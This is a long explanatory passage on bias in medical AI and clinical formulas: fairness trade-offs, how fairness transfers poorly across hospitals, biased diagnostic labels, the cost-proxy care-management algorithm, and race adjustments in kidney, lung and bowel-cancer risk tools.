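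Zhang and colleagues tested the method on skin lesions from HAM10000 and divided patients into six subgroups by age and sex. The gap in the table is the difference in true positive rate (one minus the miss rate) between the best-served and worst-served subgroups.

| Training method | Gap | Overall AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| GroupDRO | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Adversarial | 0.42 | 0.96 |
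| Resampling | 0.31 | 0.96 |
| Reweighting | 0.28 | 0.97 |
| Adversarial, allowing for diagnosis | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| CMAC-MMD | 0.26 | 0.97 |

CMAC-MMD was much better than standard training but only slightly better than reweighting, which is far simpler. The test set included only 8 malignant lesions from men aged 40 or under and 13 from women of that age, so a single lesion could change the gap by around 10 points. The paper's own counts of missed cancers in each subgroup imply a smaller improvement, from 28 points to 20. By the same counts, missed cancers fell from 64 to 46 out of 379 and fell in every subgroup, so the method did not narrow the gap by levelling down.

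The results for glaucoma are less convincing. The reported gap between eight subgroups fell from 0.41 to 0.31, but the gap calculated from the published counts widened slightly, from 30 points to 32. AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.72, which could be due to chance. The model missed 549 of 721 glaucoma cases with standard training and 521 (72%) with CMAC-MMD.

Matching the distributions of scores across subgroups can help if a model's predictions are needlessly uncertain for some patients. But if the disease really is harder to detect in one subgroup, the model may only be able to match the distributions by making less certain predictions for everyone else.

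### Equal errors or accurate risks

In HAM10000, 37.7% of the lesions from men over 60 were malignant, compared with 6.3% of those from women aged 40 or under. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in 2016 that two reasonable standards of fairness conflict when disease frequency differs between groups like this.

Let *p* be the share of a subgroup that is ill, *x* the average predicted risk of its ill patients and *y* the average predicted risk of its healthy ones. If the model is calibrated, the average prediction for the whole subgroup must equal *p*:

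*px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, so *y* = *p*(1 − *x*) / (1 − *p*)

Suppose 20% of group A and 5% of group B are ill, and a model's average predicted risk in each group matches these rates. If the average for ill patients is 60% in both groups, the average for healthy patients must be 10% in group A but only about 2% in group B. Such a model can have equal averages across groups for both ill and healthy patients only if the disease is equally common in each group or the predictions are perfect.

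A test with a yes-or-no result has a similar problem. If it finds 80% of ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones in both groups, a positive result is correct 67% of the time in group A and 30% of the time in group B. If a doctor operated on everyone with a positive result, a much larger share of the operations in group B would be unnecessary.

A hospital can still have calibrated risks and equal miss rates by setting a separate threshold for each subgroup. It would then treat some patients while leaving others at the same risk untreated, which is hard to justify if the treatment has the same benefits and harms for both.

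In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, using either standard training or one of five methods for reducing bias. With standard training, the miss rate for enlarged hearts differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some of the bias-reducing methods closed this gap with a similar AUC. But among models trained to recognise X-rays with no sign of disease, those with more equal error rates tended to have less equal calibration.

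This finding can be consistent with MEDFAIR's because Yang and colleagues measured error rates at a threshold, while MEDFAIR mainly measured AUC. Raising all of a subgroup's scores can equalise miss rates without improving how the model ranks patients within that subgroup. Some of these training methods may therefore achieve little more than setting a separate threshold for each subgroup would.

Other measures of fairness can conflict with medical need more directly. Demographic parity, for example, means flagging the same share of every subgroup. *FairMed-VLM* (2026) reports reducing the demographic parity gap from 14.2% to 6.2% while raising average accuracy from 73.1% to 78.3%. The gain in accuracy is useful, but skin cancer is more common in old men than in young women, so a model that flagged both groups at the same rate would make mistakes in at least one of them.

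### At another hospital

Yang and colleagues also tested their Boston models on X-rays from elsewhere. Models with a high AUC in Boston tended to have a high AUC at the new sites too, but fairness was much less predictable. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic they examined, the models with the smallest gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, the relationship between gaps in Boston and gaps elsewhere was positive but weak.

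One model trained in California wrongly classified ill men and women as healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, its rate of this error rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 for men. Moving a model to a new place can therefore make it unfair without improving it for anyone, if the move harms one group more than the other.

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, found a larger change. They trained a model on 12,024 skin cases from the United States and counted it as accurate if the correct condition was among its top three guesses. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points for patients in the United States but 12.86 for those in Colombia. Statistical tests showed that the patients' ages, the frequency of some conditions and the images themselves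 all differed between the two countries.

Equal miss rates and false positive rates should carry over to a new site if patients from the same subgroup with the same diagnosis produce similar images at both sites. A new camera or a later stage of disease can make the images differ. Schrouff and colleagues note that the changes they found are more complex than most methods for preserving fairness assume.

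Improvements in fairness sometimes carry over to new data. Zhang and colleagues tested their skin models on a second collection, BCN20000, where the gap was 0.15 with CMAC-MMD and 0.23 with standard training. Both models ranked patients much less well there, with AUCs of 0.76 and 0.77. Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An (2026) did not find the improvement in fairness they sought in data from the US Medicare and Medicaid programmes.

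Yang and colleagues found that the models that encoded the least demographic information were often the fairest at new hospitals. This is consistent with the proof by Jones and colleagues that removing such information has no benefit, because the proof applies only when the new patients resemble the old ones. A hospital that buys a model should still measure how the model's errors differ across groups of its own patients.

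### When the labels are wrong

These methods normally treat the training labels as correct. In the earlier example of 100 men and 100 women with heart disease, doctors diagnosed 95 of the men and 80 of the women. Suppose a developer equalises the miss rates, so that the model misses 20% of the diagnosed patients of each sex, and it flags none of the undiagnosed ones. It will find 76 of the ill men and 64 of the ill women. Its true miss rates are therefore 24% for men and 36% for women, but an audit that used the doctors' labels would show no gap.

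Giving a small subgroup more weight also gives more weight to its wrong labels. Weighting by subgroup and diagnosis together could partly make up for missed diagnoses in women, because diagnosed women would count for more and women labelled healthy for less. But if women have the disease less often, the same weights could make the model overestimate their risk, and the labels alone can't show whether women are underdiagnosed or have less disease. Choosing separate thresholds with these labels would fit the thresholds to the wrong diagnoses. Removing subgroup information has a better chance in theory, since a model that can't distinguish women from men can't learn to underdiagnose women specifically. But when Jones and colleagues deliberately introduced wrong labels in one subgroup, adversarial training to remove subgroup information gave that subgroup little benefit, even when the model was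 tested against the correct labels.

Wrong labels can also mislead researchers who compare the methods. Fitzpatrick17k, one of MEDFAIR's datasets, is often used to test fairness across skin tones. According to Zhang and colleagues, experts reviewed 3% of its images and considered only 69% of those clearly diagnostic of the labeled condition. Biopsy results would be a better standard for skin cancer, but they exist only for patients whose doctors were concerned enough to order a biopsy.

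## How do clinicians' judgements enter the records a model learns from?

Before a patient appears in a dataset as ill, someone has to refer her to a clinic, order a test and write down a diagnosis. If clinicians judge some groups differently at any of these steps, the difference ends up in the labels or the inputs. Developers usually treat the resulting data as fact, and Ghassemi and Nsoesie (2022, *In medicine, how do we machine learn anything real?*) admit that researchers like themselves have sometimes done so.

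### Random disagreement and systematic error

Experts often disagree for no systematic reason. For example, two experts may score the same sleep recording differently because the recording is ambiguous or one of them is tired. If these errors affect every subgroup equally, adding readers reduces them. If three readers each misjudge 20% of scans independently, the majority will be wrong on only about 10%.

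Having several clinicians label each case doesn't correct a mistake they all make. If three clinicians learned from textbooks that show a rash only on pale skin, they will tend to miss it in the same dark-skinned patients, and their majority vote will be wrong about as often as a single clinician's label. A model trained on their labels will learn the mistake as though it were correct.

Random errors can still affect fairness a little, because they average out less in a subgroup with few cases. More cases or more readers would solve that problem.

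### Who gets referred

*Measured treatment differences between sexes and genders* (Veenhuizen and O'Malley, 2026), a review from the University of St Andrews, includes an American study of people with Parkinson's disease. Women's odds of referral for deep brain stimulation, an implant that relieves symptoms, were about half those of men. After referral, women and men were about equally likely to have the operation. A model trained on the surgical clinic's records could not detect the difference in referral, because those records leave out the women who were not referred.

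Late referral, by contrast, limits which stages of disease are recorded. As in the earlier ultrasound example, a clinic that sees women only when their symptoms are severe will have few records of early disease in women.

Records can't show why a doctor didn't refer someone. Among the Parkinson's patients who did not have surgery, for example, women were more likely than men to have chosen against it. Experiments can isolate the doctor's judgement better. In 1999 a team led by Kevin Schulman showed 720 doctors recorded interviews with actors who played patients with chest pain and followed the same script. The doctors decided whether to recommend cardiac catheterisation, which uses a thin tube to find blockages in the heart's arteries. They recommended it for 85% of Black patients and 91% of white patients, and the whole difference came from Black women, for whom the rate was 79%. Ghassemi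 and Nsoesie overstate this result when they write that doctors were "much less likely" to recommend the procedure for Black patients.

### Who gets tested

Developers often label untested patients as healthy without knowing whether they were ill. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, note that this is standard in models that predict sepsis and infections caught in hospital. Training only on tested patients would avoid the assumption, but the model might then apply only to the few people whom doctors already suspect of being ill.

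Different testing rates are not necessarily unfair, because one group may be at lower risk. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens use "undertesting" only for cases where patients in one group are less likely to get a test than patients at the same risk in another group. The figures below are invented for a case where the test is always right and, within each group, doctors test ill and healthy patients at the same rate.

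| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Truly ill | 100 | 100 |
| Share tested | 90% | 60% |
| Ill and recorded as ill | 90 | 60 |
| Ill but recorded as healthy | 10 | 40 |
| Average risk according to the records | 9% | 6% |
| True average risk | 10% | 10% |

A model that fits these records perfectly learns, wrongly, that group B is a third less likely to be ill. If it flags exactly the patients recorded as ill, it misses 10% of the ill patients in group A and 40% in group B. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to test would probably test even fewer people from group B, and its next records would contain even fewer of their cases.

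Undertesting doesn't always make a model perform worse for one group than another. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens proved that if nothing in the records distinguishes the groups and the disease looks the same in both, the model treats them alike and underestimates the risk for everyone. In their simulations, where each patient had ten measurements, the gap in AUC between the groups grew when doctors undertested the group at higher risk. It was at most 0.01 when they undertested the group at lower risk, which had fewer cases to miss. A gap also appeared when the disease looked different in the two groups and doctors used testing criteria that suited only one. AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so the model's risk estimates could still be too low for one group.

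Racial differences in laboratory testing can be small between comparable patients. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) examined emergency visits at teaching hospitals in Boston and Michigan. In Boston, 69.6% of White patients' visits included a complete blood count, compared with 60.5% of Black patients' visits. But the White patients were nine years older on average, and nurses had judged their cases more urgent. When the team matched visits by age, sex, complaint and urgency, the difference fell from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7.

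After matching, the rate of blood cultures, which detect serious infections, was 10.3% for White patients and 9.5% for Black patients. Black patients were more likely to have a troponin test, which detects damage to the heart muscle (19.3% against 17.2%). The Michigan results were similar. A model trained on these records might therefore slightly underestimate Black patients' risk of infection and overestimate their risk of heart damage. The study shows only a difference in care. The team did not know which untested patients were ill, so it could not check whether a model had learned this difference.

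### Who gets diagnosed and treated

A diagnosis depends on the test used as well as the doctor's judgement. The University of Edinburgh's *The heart attack gender gap* describes a study of people who came to hospital with chest pain, including 22,562 women. A more sensitive blood test raised the number of women identified with a heart attack or heart muscle injury from 3,521 to 4,991. That is 22% of the women, about the same as the 21% of men. Labels based on the older test would have put the women's figure at 16%.

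Better diagnosis did not lead to equal treatment. 15% of women had a stent or a bypass operation, compared with 34% of men. Some of this difference may be appropriate, because not all heart muscle injuries come from a blocked artery. But if a developer used "had a stent or bypass" as the label for "needed a stent or bypass", the model would learn that women need these procedures less than half as often as men.

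The St Andrews review suggests that such differences are common. Veenhuizen and O'Malley found 41 papers from 2018 to 2023 that measured differences in the care of male and female patients. Of the 38 that used only past records, 33 found a statistically significant difference, as did 25 of the 29 that adjusted for other factors. Women were generally less likely than men to have invasive procedures, and women treated with drugs were less likely to get the recommended ones. In one of the better studies, women's odds of having a blocked heart artery reopened were 40% lower than men's after adjustment.

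However, women with dementia were more likely than men to receive drugs for it, and two studies of diabetes found no difference in care. The totals also count significant differences in either direction, so they don't measure how much worse off women were. Thirteen of the 38 papers did not describe the patients' other illnesses, and few compared the care with guidelines for each sex, so the review can't show how much of the difference was unfair. Perets, Stagno and colleagues (2024), in *Inherent Bias in Electronic Health Records*, faced the same problem on a larger scale and excluded 45 papers from their review because those papers showed differences between groups without evidence of bias.

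In the news article *Women receive less active medical treatment than men*, Sandle (2026) presents the St Andrews review as a warning for healthcare AI. The warning is reasonable, but the review did not examine any models.

Unequal attention to patients can also affect a model's inputs. An older study described in the University of Aberdeen's *Gap between sexes in care of common heart condition* found that doctors were less likely to record cholesterol, blood pressure and smoking for women with angina than for men with angina, and that the women were less likely to have an exercise test. Developers often replace a missing value with an average, so if nobody measured a woman's dangerously high cholesterol, the model would receive a typical value instead.

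### Pain, and the words in the notes

No blood test measures pain, so the record depends heavily on whether clinicians believe the patient. In 2016 a team led by Kelly Hoffman asked 222 white medical students and junior doctors whether they agreed with false statements about biology, such as "Black people have thicker skin than white people." About half thought at least one was possibly true. Participants also read about a Black patient and a white patient with painful conditions. Those who accepted more of the false statements rated the Black patient's pain lower than the white patient's and recommended less accurate treatment for the Black patient, while those who accepted fewer did neither.

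That experiment used fictional patients, but prescriptions for real patients can differ too. In one study in the St Andrews review, ambulance crews' odds of giving opioids for pain were 10% lower for women than for men. If a model uses prescriptions for strong painkillers as a measure of severe pain, it will underestimate pain in people whom clinicians tend not to believe.

The words clinicians use to describe patients can also differ by the patient's race. In 2022 a team led by Michael Sun searched the notes of 18,459 patients at a Chicago hospital for negative descriptions such as "noncompliant" and "agitated". After adjusting for other characteristics, the team found that Black patients had 2.5 times the odds of white patients of having at least one such description in their notes. The study did not establish whether each description was deserved, or whether a clinical model would learn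 from it.

The words clinicians use to describe patients mostly affect a model's inputs. A model that uses notes to predict who will keep taking a new medicine may learn that patients described as noncompliant often stop, and give a low score to someone who missed appointments because she couldn't afford the bus. The notes can also affect labels, if a later doctor reads that a patient exaggerates and decides not to order a scan.

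### Evidence that models learn the difference

To show that a model has learned from unequal diagnosis, researchers need a measure of illness that doesn't depend on diagnosis. UK Biobank has one because it tested participants' blood when they enrolled, whether or not a doctor would have ordered a test. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared these results with the medical records of 186,449 participants.

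Researchers trained the same type of model twice on the same inputs, once with recorded diagnoses as labels and once with blood test results. They then used each model to select 10% of the undiagnosed participants for testing.

| | Diabetes | Kidney disease | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people with a blood result in the disease range who had no record of the disease | 19% | 32% | 62% |
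| Share of those who had a diagnosis or treatment on record within five years | 81% | 55% | 31% |
| How many fewer cases the model trained on diagnoses found | 26% | 23% | 29% |

For diabetes, all the missed cases were among non-white participants. The model trained on diagnoses found 32% of the undiagnosed non-white participants whose blood results were in the diabetes range, while the model trained on blood results found 89%. The two models' results did not differ for white participants. This is direct evidence that a model can learn to predict who gets diagnosed instead of who is ill.

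However, the improvement required much more testing. The model trained on blood results selected 74% of non-white participants for testing, up from 26%, and only about 3% of those it selected had a result in the diabetes range. The blood measure can also be higher in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar, so some of the extra cases may not have been diabetes.

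Disadvantaged groups are sometimes more likely than better-off groups to have a condition recorded. Among people with undiagnosed anaemia, non-white participants were 14 percentage points more likely than white participants to have a diagnosis or treatment recorded within five years, and the most deprived fifth were 11 points more likely than the least deprived fifth. The severity of the anaemia did not explain these differences. A developer who assumed that doctors always underdiagnose disadvantaged groups would have corrected these labels in the wrong direction.

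Doctors may have had good reason not to record some of the missing diagnoses. They recorded only 23% of the mildest cases of anaemia within five years, but 54% of the most severe. Many abnormal results were also temporary. Of the people with anaemia at enrolment who were still undiagnosed when UK Biobank retested their blood a few years later, only 26% still had it.

### Why more data and good test scores don't help

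If the hospital in the worked example collected data on ten times as many patients, it would record 900 cases in group A and 600 in group B. The model would still estimate risks of 9% and 6%, but more precisely.

Training for equal miss rates would not help either, because a model that reproduces the records appears to miss nobody in both groups. Forcing the model to flag the same share of each group would help here, but only because the groups happen to be equally ill, which the records can't show.

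Test patients drawn from the same records have labels that are wrong in the same way, so the model that misses 40 of group B's 100 ill patients would get a perfect score. A better model that found all 100 would appear to raise 40 false alarms, and the developer might reject it.

Jeong and colleagues found this with anaemia. They compared models trained on four kinds of label, including diagnoses made in the five years after enrolment. The model trained on those later diagnoses was the best of the four at predicting them, but the worst at identifying who had anaemia at enrolment. A developer who tested the models against later diagnoses would therefore have chosen the wrong one.

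Leaving untested patients out of the data causes a different problem. Suppose 1,000 people with chest pain have normal electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity), and 100 of them have a heart problem that the ECG can't detect. Doctors notice other warning signs and catheterise 90 of those 100, but only 90 of the 900 healthy people. Half of the catheterised patients with normal ECGs are ill, compared with about 1% of those who weren't catheterised. If doctors catheterise nearly everyone with an abnormal ECG, and 30% of them are ill, a model trained only on catheterised patients will learn that a normal ECG signals a higher risk than an abnormal one.

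A model trained only on patients whom clinicians chose to test can fail on patients they did not test. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three ECG models on catheterised patients from an American emergency department to predict who would receive a stent or bypass. Among catheterised patients, the AUC was 0.74 to 0.77. Among patients who had neither catheterisation nor a stress test, the models predicted death and other major heart problems within 30 days with an AUC of 0.38 to 0.48, worse than chance.

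The two figures measure different outcomes, so some of the drop may have another cause. But the choice of label clearly mattered. Among the untested patients, models trained on kinds of heart attack visible on an ECG had an AUC of 0.68 to 0.71, while a model trained on unstable angina, which often isn't visible, had an AUC of 0.31. The study compared tested with untested patients, not demographic groups. If doctors rarely test a group, more of its members would be among the patients for whom such a model fails.

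### Repairing the labels

The most reliable way to correct for missed cases is to measure the disease in people whom doctors did not choose to test. A hospital can do this with a random sample. In the worked example, 400 people in group B had no test. If the hospital tested a random 100 of them and found 10 ill, it could estimate that its records were missing about 40 cases. Jeong and colleagues recommend using such measurements as labels where they exist, or adding the cases they reveal to the recorded ones.

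Other outcomes that don't depend on a diagnosis also have faults. Death is hard to misrecord, but whether a patient dies depends on the treatment they received. A machine's readings can also be biased, as the pulse oximeter's are.

A cheaper approach is to model who gets tested and correct for it. In group B, where doctors tested 60% of patients, each tested patient would count as 1/0.6, or about 1.67, people. The 60 recorded cases then become 100, the true number. But this works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the decision to test and the risk of disease. If doctors had used unrecorded signs of illness to choose whom to test, and had found 80 of the 100 cases, the same correction would give about 133.

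The chance that a sick person is diagnosed is also hard to estimate from records alone, because a group may have few diagnoses because its members are healthy or because doctors miss their illnesses. Jeong and colleagues could estimate it because they had blood results for every participant. Their corrected model found more cases of kidney disease and anaemia than the uncorrected one. When they assumed blood results were available for only a random 10% of the training participants, a model trained directly on those results did as well as the corrected model for diabetes and kidney disease, and better for anaemia. A hospital that can afford to test a random sample of patients may therefore not need the correction.

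If the original evidence still exists, such as an X-ray or a biopsy slide, specialists can reread it without knowing the patient's race, sex or first diagnosis. Rereading can't help patients who never had the test, and it can't correct a fault in the standard that the specialists apply. For example, radiologists grade knee arthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. A blinded reader who uses the scale will still miss any damage that it leaves out.

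Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade of arthritis. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the grade may miss something inside it. To find out, in 2021 a team led by Emma Pierson trained a network on knee X-rays to predict the pain that patients reported instead of the radiologist's grade. They used data from 4,172 people and kept 1,295 of them for testing.

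The average difference in pain between Black patients and other patients was 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced this gap by only 9%, while adjusting for the network's prediction reduced it by 43%. According to slides from the National Academies, the network also explained 2.0 times as much of the pain gap by income as the grade did, and 3.6 times as much of the gap by education. Much of the pain that the grade doesn't explain therefore seems to have a cause visible in the knee.

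Networks can recognise race from some medical images, but this one probably did more than predict more pain for Black patients, because it also predicted pain better than the grade did among patients of the same race. The make-up of the training data mattered as well as the label. A network trained without any Black patients explained about half as much of the racial gap as networks trained on equally large but diverse sets.

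The network still explained only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade, and the team could not tell which features the network used. If surgeons used its predictions instead of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery would rise from 11% to 22%. The study did not test whether those patients would benefit from an operation. The method may be difficult to repeat for other conditions because, according to the National Academies slides, hospitals have many X-rays with a radiologist's interpretation but far fewer with the patient's own account of the pain.

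## How do researchers' choices build bias into a model?

Emma Pierson's team learned more from knee X-rays by training a network to predict the patient's reported pain instead of the radiologist's grade. Researchers choose this target before training begins. They also choose which problem to work on, which variables to use, whom to leave out and how to measure success. Any of these choices can disadvantage some patients, even if every record is accurate.

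### Which problem to solve

Norori and colleagues point out that developers tend to work on the problems they consider most urgent, which may not be the ones that matter most to patients. Money also affects the choice. In KFF's *AI* (2026), a podcast from an American health policy organisation, Toyin Ajayi estimates that roughly 60% of investment in healthcare AI goes to billing, coding and risk adjustment, which all help someone get paid. Ajayi runs a company that cares for people on low incomes, so she has an interest in moving that money towards care. If nobody builds a model for a disease that mostly affects poor patients, an auditor has no error rates to compare.

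### Predicting cost instead of illness

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for care-management programmes. These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, similar tools assess about 200 million people in the United States each year.

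The programmes are expensive, so health systems want to offer them to the patients with the greatest need. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. It predicted the patient's total medical costs in the following year. Cost was a proxy target, a recorded quantity used in place of the real interest, which here was illness.

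The researchers obtained the scores, costs, diagnoses and test results of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They compared Black and White patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

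To estimate the effect on selection, the team simulated a list without this difference. They took a White patient just above the threshold and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the White patient was healthier. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of patients above the threshold who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling anyone who scored above the 55th percentile, which gave them a chance to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from picking at random among patients with similar scores, so the doctors' choices made little difference.

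### Why balanced data would not have helped

The algorithm predicted costs well for both groups. At the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. An auditor who compared the predictions with the cost label would have found almost nothing wrong.

The bias arose because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Black patients' costs were lower for specialists and surgery but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of cover can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several other causes, including transport, demands from work and childcare, discrimination, and distrust of the health system. They cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when researchers assigned them to a Black doctor.

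Suppose White patients with four chronic illnesses cost an average of $12,000 a year and Black patients with four cost $10,200. Training on more Black patients could make the $10,200 estimate more precise, but it would still be lower than $12,000. A model that predicted both averages perfectly would rank the White patients higher, although both groups are equally ill. Adding race to the inputs would also have done little, because the scores already matched each group's costs closely.

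This is human bias, because it came from the developers' decision to use cost as a measure of need. The cost records were accurate, and a better method of predicting cost would not have removed the bias. Obermeyer and colleagues call it algorithmic bias, using the phrase in its broad sense.

The industry missed the problem because it usually judged algorithms by how well they predicted cost. The Society of Actuaries used that measure to compare ten widely used algorithms, including this one, so an algorithm that was better at finding sick patients could have scored worse.

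### What changing the target achieved

The researchers then trained three models of their own in the same way, without using race, but with different targets. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic illnesses that would flare up. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% of a test group.

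| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Share of patients who were Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at finding what it was trained to predict, but never by more than about 4 percentage points. The Black share of the selected patients, however, nearly doubled from one target to another. A developer could have defended any of these targets as reasonable, so such a choice can go unnoticed.

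The 26.7% is well below the better-known 46.5% from the simulation. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses in the year in question, which a model can only predict, so 26.7% is probably a better guide to what a hospital could achieve by changing the target.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, and kept everything else the same. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The test used existing records, so it doesn't show whether the change got any Black patients more care or made them healthier.

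### Which variables to use, and whom to leave out

Developers often include every variable that improves a model's predictions. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024), which revisits the care-management case, argues that this can backfire when the target is a proxy. Suppose people who live near a hospital are, on average, slightly healthier than people who live far away, but spend more on care at the same level of illness. Adding distance to the model would improve its predictions of cost but move healthier people up the list. The paper's rule is to leave out a variable if, after allowing for the other variables, it is related to the proxy in one direction and to the true outcome in the other. Applying this rule requires a measure of the true outcome for at least a sample of patients.

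Rules about who can take part can also introduce bias. The care-management programme required continuous insurance, so a better target could not have helped someone who lost their cover between jobs, however ill they were. Researchers can also exclude people unintentionally. Arias-Duart and colleagues report that researchers in the Spanish project on diseases of ageing had to shorten some study protocols that were too demanding for participants. Otherwise, the frailest people would probably have been the most likely to drop out.

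### Race in kidney formulas

Unlike the care-management algorithm, many clinical formulas deliberately include race. Doctors use a patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. According to HCPLive (2026), they used a different calculation for Black patients for almost four decades. Studies had found higher creatinine in Black participants than in others with the same kidney function, and researchers attributed this, on weak evidence, to greater muscle mass. A widely used 2009 formula multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients.

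This multiplier delayed transplants. According to CU Anschutz, a medical campus in Colorado, patients who are not yet on dialysis start to earn priority on the US transplant waiting list when their estimated kidney function falls below 20. With the multiplier, a Black patient's estimate reached 20 only when the formula would otherwise have given 17.3. If that patient's kidney function was falling by 2 points a year, they started to earn priority about 16 months later than they would have without the multiplier.

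In 2021 a national task force recommended a new formula for estimating kidney function that leaves out race, but it is not more accurate for everyone. When a team led by Lesley Inker compared the formulas with direct measurements, the old one overestimated kidney function by a median of 3.7 points in Black participants and 0.5 in others. The new one underestimated it by 3.6 points in Black participants and overestimated it by 3.9 in others. For a Black patient who needs a transplant, an underestimate is the safer error. But doctors also use these estimates to set drug doses, and an underestimate could lead them to give too little of a drug or withhold it.

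Changing the formula did not restore the waiting time patients had already lost, so in 2023 the network that runs the US transplant system required hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black candidates whom the old formula had held back. The American Kidney Fund reports that over 21,000 people were credited with an average of just over a year and a half of additional waiting time. According to Hooper, Lundy & Bookman's *Corrections to Race-Based Kidney Function Estimates*, a 2026 study linked the policy to 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black patients, with no reduction in access for other groups. Since donor kidneys are scarce, some other patients probably waited longer, but the delay may have been spread across too many people to detect.

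Health systems have adopted the new formula unevenly, as McGovern (2026) notes in *From Equation to Equity*. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations called for using it in medication decisions too.

### Race in lung formulas

To test a patient's lungs, doctors measure how much air the patient can blow out and compare it with the amount expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Many formulas lowered the expected amount by 10% to 15% for Black patients, because surveys had found smaller average volumes in Black people. Those averages could partly reflect poverty, polluted air or untreated illness, in which case the formulas treated the effects of disadvantage as normal.

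Suppose a patient blows out 3 litres and the expected amount is 4 litres, so the result is 75% of normal. If the formula lowers the expected amount by 12% because the patient is Black, the result becomes 85%. A doctor who investigates anything below 80% would then send the patient home.

The American Thoracic Society, which represents lung specialists, has urged doctors to replace race-based evaluation of lung function. In 2024 a team led by James Diao projected that switching to race-neutral formulas across the United States would raise annual disability payments by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and lower them by about $0.5 billion for White veterans. More Black patients would also have a recorded lung problem, which could bring earlier treatment but could disqualify some from jobs such as firefighting. The projections don't show whether patients' health would improve.

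Other fields have made similar changes. WHYY, a public radio station in Philadelphia, reported in 2024 that the American Heart Association had removed race from a common heart disease risk calculator. Obstetricians are also no longer supposed to use race to estimate the risk of a vaginal birth after a caesarean. KFF's brief *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (November 2026) describes a growing number of specialties and institutions that have moved away from race-based tools. But dozens of tools still used race in March 2026, according to a news story in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026).

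### The case for including race

Removing race from a model can also harm Black patients. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied the prediction of bowel cancer in 77,836 adults, 69% of whom were Black. Doctors treat a family history of the disease as a warning sign, but they may not ask about it, and patients may not know. Black participants were more likely than White participants to say they didn't know their family history (7.2% against 4.4%) and less likely to report a family history of the disease (5.9% against 8.4%), although they developed the cancer slightly more often.

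Among White participants, reporting a family history was associated with 1.74 times the odds of cancer. Among Black participants the odds ratio was 0.98, so reported family history was almost no help in predicting cancer. A model without race has to give family history the same weight for everyone, so it lowers its risk estimate too much for Black patients who report none.

The team compared a model without race to one that included race and let the effect of family history differ by race. The model without race underestimated Black participants' risk and overestimated White participants' risk, while the model with race was better calibrated for both. Among the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, the Black share rose from 66.1% to 74.4% when the model included race. If doctors used the model with race to decide whom to screen, more Black patients would qualify.

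Ranking barely improved, with the AUC for Black participants rising from 0.608 to 0.611. Poor family history data probably explain only part of the result. Few participants reported any family history, so most of the change in who counted as high risk must have come from the higher overall risk that the model assigned to Black participants. Zink and colleagues think this higher risk reflects several things, including unequal screening and access to care. The practical argument still holds, because a Black patient at higher risk needs screening whatever the cause.

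Whether a model should include race depends partly on the decision it informs. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, distinguish decisions where patient and doctor both want an accurate prediction from those where patients compete for something scarce. If race predicts an outcome in ways the other variables do not capture, including it can improve the first kind of decision for every group. Bowel cancer screening is mostly of this kind, because a test that isn't worthwhile burdens the patient. On a transplant list, however, every patient wants priority, and giving someone lower priority because of their race is much harder to justify.

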